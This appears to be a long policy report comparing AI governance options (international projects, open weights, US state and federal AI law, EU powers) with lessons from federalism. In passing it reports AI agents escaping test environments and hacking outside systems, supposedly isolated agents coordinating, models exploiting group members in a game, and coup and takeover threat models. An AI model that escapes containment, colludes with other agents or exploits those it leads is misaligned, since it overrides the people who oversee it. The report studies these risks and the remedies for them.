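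The United States would have to accept these limits. To win its agreement, the proposal relies partly on shared costs and access to foreign talent, and partly on threats, such as the Netherlands withholding the machines that make advanced chips. Such threats are hard to imagine today, but governments that expected AGI soon might be much more willing to make them. The author tentatively favored an international project but has since become more hesitant, partly because an intelligence explosion may be milder than expected and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

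A project run by all the world's countries would share control more widely. Forethought argues that the United States would probably refuse to join, and that worldwide democratic control might increase the risk of authoritarianism. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a smaller coalition. This survey is weak evidence for giving most of humanity so little say. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested a coalition that develops several systems in coordination, which would avoid depending on a single project.

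### Open weights and computers pooled over the internet

Open weights already give people outside the leading companies access to strong AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how Chinese labs have gained users through permissive licenses and low prices, while American companies have kept a narrow lead with proprietary models.

The case for open weights as a restraint on power is that nobody can cut off access to a model people have already downloaded. A company that charged too much, or quietly trained its AI to favor its own interests, would lose users to the open alternative. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Many people could therefore keep a fairly capable system whatever a company or government decided.

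The same permanence makes misuse harder to stop. A company can refuse a request to a model it hosts or close an abuser's account, but it cannot recall weights it has published. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

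The delay between closed and open models reduces this danger somewhat. Open models trail by six to seven months in cyber skills, so defenders can use the best closed models to find flaws before attackers can download an equally good one. But this helps only if users install the fixes in time.

Open weights also restrain the leading companies less than advocates hope, because people who download a model can run it but can't necessarily build its successor. Running millions of copies takes chips that mostly belong to a few firms. New open models will keep appearing only as long as companies choose to publish them.

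Training over the internet might remove that dependence. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two methods that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company connects its own data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their computers without a central coordinator. "Community training" is a clearer name in a report on federalism, where "decentralised" could suggest local government.

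Both methods give copies of a model different parts of the training data and periodically combine what the copies learn. Newer algorithms can cut the communication this requires by a factor of up to 500, which makes ordinary internet connections fast enough. The computers training a model called INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes. The startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research trained models with about 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. These models did worse on tests than others of similar size, and no project had yet completely removed central coordination.

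Supporters of community training hope for collectively owned models that can rival those of the largest companies. Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago, whom Kryś and colleagues cite, argue that people will keep their economic and political power only if capability spreads widely. The older volunteer project Folding@home had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, but OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million much more powerful chips by the end of 2025. Large companies can also adopt any improvement in training that volunteers discover. Distributed training helps those companies directly, since they no longer have to find enough electricity for a huge data center in one place.

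Kryś and colleagues worry mainly that a network with no coordinator would have no obvious off switch, though they take no position on whether community training is good overall. Someone could also hide a large training run by dividing it among several cloud providers, so that each part stayed below the size that regulators look for. Community training is currently too weak to restrain the leading companies. If it became strong enough to do that, governments would also find it much harder to stop its most dangerous uses.

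## Who makes the rules for AI

A few American companies have most of the capability to build advanced AI, but many governments can make rules for them. In the United States, the states acted first, and since 2025 Republicans in Washington have tried to take away much of the states' authority to regulate AI. The dispute is about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

### State laws and the first attempts to stop them

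In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety assessments, outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents. New York adopted a similar law, and by June 2026 Illinois lawmakers had passed one that also requires independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while the ones that became law mostly required what the companies already did.

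Colorado's 2024 act instead covered businesses that use AI to make decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance, as well as the developers who supply them.

Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation. Forty attorneys general objected, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. A compromise between two Republican senators collapsed in the summer of 2025, and the Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In November, House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), but that effort also failed.

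### What an executive order can do to a state law

President Donald Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and that it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

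An executive order binds federal agencies, not states. Only the Constitution, a federal statute or treaty, or a regulation that Congress has authorized can override a state law. The president can tell government lawyers to sue, ask agencies how they read existing statutes, and attach conditions to grants where Congress has allowed them, but cannot repeal California's law or excuse a company from obeying it.

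In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement that comes close to this limit. It states that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Courts recognize implied preemption, but a policy statement only announces an agency's view. A judge would still have to find that the state law conflicts with the federal statute itself.

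A threat can deter states even without legal force, though. *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) uses the term "managed federalism" for a system in which states keep their authority but hesitate to use it. A Utah bill on AI safety and transparency won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. In Arizona, interest in a proposal to label misleading AI-generated media disappeared after the order.

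This evidence is weak, because bills fail for many reasons and Ko and Stroud had taken part in the Arizona discussions. Illinois and Connecticut, which have Democratic legislatures, passed laws covering frontier models after the order. Utah and Arizona have Republican legislatures, so the order may mainly have discouraged states run by the president's party.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It left states their usual powers over fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and it dropped the explicit funding threats. But these were only recommendations, and the December order remained in force.

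### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

The task force's first visible action was against Colorado. On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act before it took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. xAI's main argument, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), was that the rules against algorithmic discrimination would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to rework their models' output to fit the state's views. xAI also invoked the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law.

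No court has decided these questions. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that postponed enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, the agreement anticipated that a new law might replace the old one. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explain that it drops the required risk-management programs and impact assessments. Businesses must instead tell people when AI is used to make an important decision about them, explain bad outcomes and, in some cases, offer human review.

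xAI and the Justice Department thus got much of what they wanted without winning. The lawsuit probably deserves only part of the credit, since Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new law as the result of several years of negotiation, and Polis had supported the ten-year ban on state regulation.

Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. xAI sued, and in September a federal judge refused to block the ban. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, so the decision leaves open how far states may regulate AI. xAI has appealed.

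### From a three-year ban to a federal floor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

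Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill turned the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". Some conservatives disliked it too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states only from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would also give a cabinet secretary emergency power to restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it, and federal courts in Washington could review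 it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. The bill will lapse with the current Congress unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. The state laws stay in force until a new federal law is enacted, and any such law must also get past the president, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

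A federal floor would create its own disputes. If federal law required a confidential audit every six months and a state required a public one every year, it would be hard to say which protected people more. Congress could avoid the question by letting states add any duty that a company can meet without breaking federal law.

### One national rule or fifty

The simplest argument for a national rule is cost, since a company that sells the same model everywhere could have to file fifty sets of reports under fifty state laws. This argument is fairly weak for laws on frontier models, which mainly burden a few very large companies. It is stronger for laws like Colorado's first AI act, which covered ordinary employers using hiring software.

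State laws on frontier AI differ, but so far they have mostly not created the bigger problem of conflicting duties. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. The drawback is that the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there.

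National security is the best reason for federal action. A state has no intelligence agency to test whether a model could attack a power grid, and it can't negotiate with China. A federal statute could also restrain the federal government itself. The Institute for Law & AI argues that officials currently rely on powers that are legally doubtful, were not designed for frontier AI, and give the affected company no due process.

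On the other hand, states can experiment with AI rules. Illinois's audit requirement was new among the state frontier laws, and according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the June draft expanded it to require audits twice a year. States can also act when Congress does not. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity costs.

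Industry could capture lawmakers at either the federal or the state level. A company may be able to block a national rule by winning over one congressional committee, but to block state rules everywhere it would have to win over legislators in many states. However, state legislators have less staff and expertise than Congress, and companies can threaten to leave, as some did in Colorado. It is hard to tell whether the surviving state laws follow industry practice because that practice is sensible or because the industry had too much influence.

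A federal floor for catastrophic risks, with states free to go further, would keep most of the advantages of both federal and state rules. The three-year ban would have been worse because AI can change enormously in three years, and Congress might not have updated its own rules by then.

### The European Union's powers over the same companies

Neither Congress nor the president can preempt European law. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) reports that on August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the Union, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

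Anthropic and OpenAI may be early test cases. Both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

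California has also responded to the hacking incidents. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules, which may require companies to report more "loss-of-control incidents". If the federal government ignored the next escape, the EU and California could still demand an explanation. But the Commission's strongest penalty, closing the European market to a model, would not stop its developer from training it or using it in the United States.

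### One international body or several

The debate over whether the world needs a central AI authority largely began with *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). The paper drew on the history of international bodies in other fields, such as trade and the environment, and compared the options on six criteria.

| Criterion | One central body | Several separate bodies |
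|---|---|---|
| Political power | Can hold its own against other institutions | Other institutions can more easily override them |
| Efficiency and participation | Countries send experts to one set of meetings | Poorer countries cannot staff them all |
| Speed and resilience | Slow to create and change, and may fail in a crisis | Easier to adapt, and one failure leaves the rest |
| Breadth and depth | Strict rules may keep countries from joining | Small groups can adopt strict rules |
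| Forum shopping | Good design can prevent it | Countries can pick the body that suits them, for better or worse |
| Policy coordination | Can reconcile conflicting rules | May coordinate on their own, or may not |

A central body for governing AI would be more powerful and efficient, but it would also be slow and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the details of its design would matter most and that a badly designed central body could be worse than none. They expected governance to remain fragmented and advised watching whether the separate bodies began to organize themselves.

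AI governance has remained fragmented. *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi, 2024) argued that strengthening existing institutions was more realistic than building a new central one. In 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can make binding rules. The three US state laws on frontier AI are similar in scope, which suggests some self-organization. There is less sign of it between the EU and the US federal government, since the EU can impose fines while the federal reviews of new frontier models that Trump ordered in June are voluntary.

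### Two polycentric proposals

The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* proposes checks that don't require a legislature to act. It rejects plans to hand AI to "communities", because nobody can say which community should decide or how to keep an organized minority from capturing it. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom, it would instead give authority to institutions whose members learn about AI by using it. Oncologists, for example, learn how a diagnostic tool fails by using it on patients. Their licensing body could refuse to certify clinics that use an unsafe tool, malpractice insurers could charge those clinics more, and hospitals could refuse to buy it.

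These checks are attractive because most of the institutions already exist and a developer cannot overrule them. However, if Ostrom's fishers set bad rules, they lost their own catch, while a doctor's mistakes mostly harm patients. One reader of the essay warned that professionals might call a tool unsafe to protect their jobs. Insurers also have trouble with correlated failures. If thousands of hospitals use the same model, one error can produce claims from all of them at once.

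The Cosmos Institute grants that no number of such checks can undo the concentration of frontier AI in a handful of labs. Hospitals and insurers can influence a product that a lab wants to sell them, but not a model that it keeps for itself. The proposal is therefore a good way to reduce harm to patients and other users, but a poor defense against a lab that seeks political power.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems have become centers of power and should count as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They point out that these systems already screen job applicants, approve loans and influence what people believe, but they do not claim that the systems are persons. They map five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and propose a federal, polycentric system in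 which the four actors check one another.

The map is useful for finding gaps in the law. A chatbot that slightly shifts the opinions of millions of voters may not violate any individual's rights, so laws that rely on individual complaints can fail to cover it. The federal design is less convincing, because federal and polycentric systems need formally independent centers, and a developer can retrain its model and normally controls the computers it runs on. Counting the model and the company as separate actors would make power look more dispersed than it is. A model that had escaped its developer's control would be independent, but it is unclear how a court could enforce a ruling against it.

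Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also cite research showing that AI regulation focuses on deployment and later stages, after developers have made the most important design choices. The Cosmos Institute's checks have the same weakness, because a hospital can reject a model but has little say in how the developer trains it. The June draft bill would have applied earlier, by requiring developers' published plans to cover the catastrophic risks of models they use internally.

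## Where the comparison between federations and AI developers fails

People who want several advanced AI projects instead of one often reason as Madison did about the states. If several developers have comparable capability, each can resist the others, and no ruler can easily take control of them all. Written out in full, this argument has seven premises:

1. Each developer has a base of power of its own, as a state has its own taxes, officials and police.
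2. The same rules bind all the developers.
3. People can leave a developer that treats them badly.
4. Developers fail independently, so most stay sound when one goes wrong.
5. One developer's failure does little harm to anyone else.
6. Seizing power takes the help of many people, and they can refuse.
7. The others have time to respond.

No real federation meets all of these conditions. Venezuela's states had almost no money of their own, and Ohio's smoke drifts into other states. AI developers mostly do worse, although some of the gaps would be fairly easy to close.

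### Power of their own and rules in common

The president of the United States cannot dismiss a governor, who has independent support from state police, tax revenue and voters. A leading AI company has a valuable model, but it depends on chips from Taiwan and often on computers that another company owns. Its government can regulate it or take it over, and most of the leading companies are under the same government. A president who wanted control of AI could therefore put pressure on nearly all of them at once. In this respect the companies are more like Argentine provinces that depend on national transfers than like California.

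AI developers would be more independent if they owned their chips and spread them over several countries. But a company with its own chip supply, power plants and security force would be hard for a court to restrain as well as for a dictator to capture, and voters don't elect its chief executive. A law requiring the government to get a judge's approval before taking over a lab would be a better protection because it would leave ordinary regulation in place, though it would work only while the courts still functioned.

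American developers are subject to the same federal laws and courts, so the comparison with states works reasonably well within one country. It fails between countries, because no court can give orders to both an American lab and a Chinese one. De Figueiredo and Weingast argued that states must agree on what counts as a violation before they can punish one together. Governments could agree on a few violations that inspectors can measure, such as training a model above a certain size without telling the other governments. Agreeing on what makes a model safe would be much harder.

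### Leaving a leader who exploits you

Customers can switch AI companies far more easily than families can move to another town, so in this respect developers do better than most federations. But switching protects only customers, and only if the company cares about losing them.

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models groups whose members share a fixed cost of 1 per round. One member leads, and the others, called delegates, give up control of their decisions, which costs each of them another 0.6. Anyone who stays alone bears the full cost of 1. A delegate's total cost is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 in a group of two, which is worse than staying alone, and 0.33 + 0.6 = 0.93 in a group of three. Three is therefore the smallest group worth joining as a delegate.

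The leader can exploit a delegate by taking 0.4 from them every round, and delegates can leave only after every fifth round. The game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round, so exploiting one delegate for five rounds is worth about 1.96 to the leader. If the delegate then leaves for good, the leader pays a larger share of the fixed cost for the rest of the game.

| Group size | Rise in the leader's cost per round if one delegate leaves | Expected total loss | Does exploitation pay? |
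|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 15.8 | No |
| 7 | 0.024 | 2.26 | No |
| 8 | 0.018 | 1.70 | Yes |

A group of three to seven agents is worth joining and small enough that members can restrain its leader by threatening to leave. Larger groups save their members more money, but each member matters less to the leader. Thirty agents need at least five such groups, because four groups of seven hold only 28.

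The upper limit also depends on whether delegates notice that they are being exploited. If an exploited delegate notices and leaves only a quarter of the time, the limit falls from seven to four. Similarly, in an experiment that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite, Chilean fishers often formed a single group when monitoring was cheap, but more and much smaller groups when there was no monitoring.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran the game with thirty AI agents, all using GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. They ran five matched pairs of simulations, and each simulation lasted twenty periods of five rounds. In each pair, one simulation started with all the agents in a single group under a randomly chosen leader, and the other started with every agent alone. Of the 200 periods, 117 counted as polycentric, meaning that at least two groups had three to seven members.

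| | Began in one group | Began alone |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric periods | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Delegates' time under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from cooperation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means that the delegates as a whole would have been better off alone. Groups repeatedly formed, grew to as many as 14 members, and lost the delegates their leaders had exploited. The agents thus readily formed several centers, but this did little for the delegates.

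The main reason is that leaders in the simulations could replace the members they lost, whereas the calculation above assumes they can't. Exploited delegates had to leave at the next opportunity, but before each later choice of a group, a delegate who had left had a 50% chance of regaining the option to rejoin. Real people put up with a lot, so forced departure should have made leaving a stronger threat than it usually is. That makes the amount of exploitation discouraging. But the instructions told every agent to maximize its own payoff, so the results are weak evidence of how these models would lead a group without being told to be selfish.

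Five pairs are also too few to rely much on the gap between 42.2% and 52.9%. The difference in who gained is more consistent. Delegates as a group gained in all five simulations that began with separate agents and lost in four of the five that began with a single leader.

An AI company with millions of customers resembles a very large group in that losing one person hardly affects it, though losing a hospital chain or a government department would. Individual customers would have more influence if they could take their data with them and contracts were short. In the model, delegates who can leave after every round can restrain the leader of a group of 16. None of this helps people who were never customers, or puts much pressure on a lab that keeps its best AI model for itself.

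### Many centers that make the same mistakes

Elinor Ostrom's case for redundancy depends on failures having separate causes, but AI companies train their models on much of the same text by similar methods.

Different AI developers' models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had built them.

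A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of independent judges. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the judges are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, and checked the answers against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Panels of people were equivalent to about twice as many independent judges as the models were.

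Mixing models from different companies did not help. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the number of effective votes fell to 1.9. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently, but Kim and colleagues found a link between accuracy and shared errors, which suggests that better models will be more alike.

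Other tasks give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

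This is a problem for plans in which one company's model checks another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim. If each accepts it with probability *p*₁ and *p*₂ respectively, and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance is *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found by one method for models from the same family, both would accept 4.2%. With 0.26, the figure for different families, both would accept 3.3%.

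In the data, mixing model families reduced shared mistakes by about one percentage point according to one method and slightly increased them according to another. The rate of shared mistakes ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing an accurate checker matters more than choosing one from a different company.

All of these studies are about wrong answers to test questions, which differ from abuses of power. The danger of a chief executive trying to rule the country is separate at each company, and the studies give no reason to expect five executives to try at once, so this part of the comparison with states holds fairly well. The studies are more relevant to AI takeover, because if similar training gives every leading model a similar flaw, having five models offers little protection.

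In a rare comparison of how models use authority, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol 1,988 decisions that Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, had faced as a leader. Sol chose to start exploiting someone in 41.8% of them and Luna in 31.8%. They agreed 66% of the time, compared with the 53% expected by chance at those rates. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly stressed that departing members could be replaced, while Luna's mostly stressed the higher costs after they left. This suggests that even models from one company can use power differently, though a single test in which models were told to act in their own interest can't establish how much.

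Separate systems may also fail to stay separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined AI agents that were supposed to be isolated but had coordinated with one another.

AI could make real federations less diverse. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If fifty state governments relied on one model to draft regulations or assess benefit claims, they might all make the same mistake at the same time, despite being legally independent.

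The remedy is to measure independence instead of counting companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends testing how similarly models behave and checking whether that similarity predicts the failures that matter. Human reviewers also help because their mistakes tend to differ from the models' mistakes.

Better tests would not remove the competitive pressure that acts on everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. A company that keeps people in charge of every important decision will be slower and more expensive than one that lets AI decide, so it will lose business. Countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Independent leaders can therefore all hand decisions to AI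 without coordinating, and adding more competitors may only increase the pressure to do so.

Requiring human oversight everywhere would reduce this pressure. But Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly a stopgap, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that kept such a rule could also fall behind countries that didn't.

### One release that affects everyone

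Bad rules for Maine's lobster fishery don't affect fisheries in Oregon, but a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model puts people everywhere at risk.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several actors can each take a step alone, harmful steps become too likely even if everyone means well. Suppose ten developers have each built a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and each considers whether publishing it would do more good than harm. Publishing would in fact do more harm, and each developer independently has a 5% chance of misjudging this. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one publishes. With *N* developers and an error rate of *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, so twenty developers would raise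 it to 64%.

When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic one. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

Independent judgment makes this problem worse. If all ten developers always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 5% instead of 40%. But independence also makes voting very effective. If at least six of the ten had to approve publication, the chance of wrongly approving it would be about three in a million.

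Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Each can demand stronger evidence than it otherwise would, on the assumption that if it alone wants to go ahead, it is probably wrong. Or they can all accept a group decision, such as a vote or an existing law. A national law solves the problem only within its own country, because the most permissive government can still allow the release. A vote also raises the question of who should take part, since the people at risk far outnumber the developers.

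Competition weakens the motive for restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect either one's decision to race. Liability that fell only on the responsible developer would affect that decision, provided the developer survived to pay.

Requiring group approval can also block justified disclosures. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably opposed the leak. A rule against publishing dangerous model weights should therefore still allow an employee to report that someone has given a model a secret loyalty.

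A veto, like a release, can also go wrong because one member's mistake is enough to trigger it. If each of the nine founders in Forethought's plan for an international project had a 5% chance of using its kill switch by mistake in a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be 37%. That risk may be acceptable for a short pause but not for a permanent shutdown. It makes sense to let one member stop the project briefly but require several to keep it stopped, just as several should have to approve an irreversible release.

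### People who can refuse

A ruler who wants to cancel an election or arrest a governor needs people to carry out the order, and they may refuse. Georgia's secretary of state refused to change the state's result in the 2020 presidential election. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even a dictatorship needs soldiers and officials, who may disobey or let others overthrow it.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside a lab could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later uses. A small group could also have sole access to AI that plans or hacks far better than anyone else's.

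Having several developers helps most against sole access. It helps somewhat against secret loyalties if rival developers can inspect one another's models. It does little to stop a president from replacing soldiers with obedient machines, because one willing supplier is enough. State governments would also lose influence if federal agencies could find and detain people with drones and software, because the agencies would no longer need local police and a state's refusal to help would barely hinder them.

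Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups and auditing them for secret loyalties. Both are sensible, but a machine's refusal is less secure than a soldier's. Someone plotting a coup has to win over many officers, any of whom may report the plot. If one model runs every unit, a single change to it could remove all the refusals. Changes to military AI should therefore need approval from more than one branch of government, and the army should use models that come from several developers and really do behave differently. A simpler rule would keep human officers in charge of arrests and lethal force. Compliance would be easy to check in peacetime, but governments would be tempted to drop the rule during a war.

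Governments also need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on AI profits to today's oil states. Gervasoni made the same comparison for Argentine provinces such as Formosa. If AI did most of the work, governments would also have less reason to compete for residents, as towns do in Tiebout's model. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would protect people from poverty, but it could leave them as dependent on the government as Formosa's public employees are on their governor. If citizens instead owned shares in AI companies outright, the shares would be harder to take away than these payments.

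The most extreme version of this future is quite speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for combining people's loss of power with uninterrupted progress in AI. One can reasonably doubt that combination, because AI development needs chip factories, electricity and paying customers, which a society in serious trouble might not keep providing. This doubt is less reassuring about coups, which can be over in a few days.

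### Who has to wait

Resistance in federations has usually been slow. California waited sixteen months for an appeals court to rule on the takeover of its National Guard, and Black Southerners waited generations for the vote. People could still end these abuses because the abusers had not become unbeatable in the meantime. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research might gain a decisive strategic advantage before a court scheduled a hearing.

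In the game in *The Delegation Dilemma*, if delegates can leave only after twenty rounds instead of five, the largest group whose leader they can restrain falls from seven to three. Centers should therefore be smaller when remedies are slow, but this is hard to reconcile with the enormous amounts of computing power that the strongest AI systems need.

Faster courts would help, but it matters more who has to wait while a court decides, as the National Guard cases showed. AI law could make developers wait by requiring approval before they train a much stronger model or use it inside the company. Regulators, and perhaps rival labs, could then see the safety evidence and object before the developer went ahead. A two-month review would delay some useful products. A country could also lose part of its lead if its rivals required no such review, so this remedy works much better with an international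 agreement.
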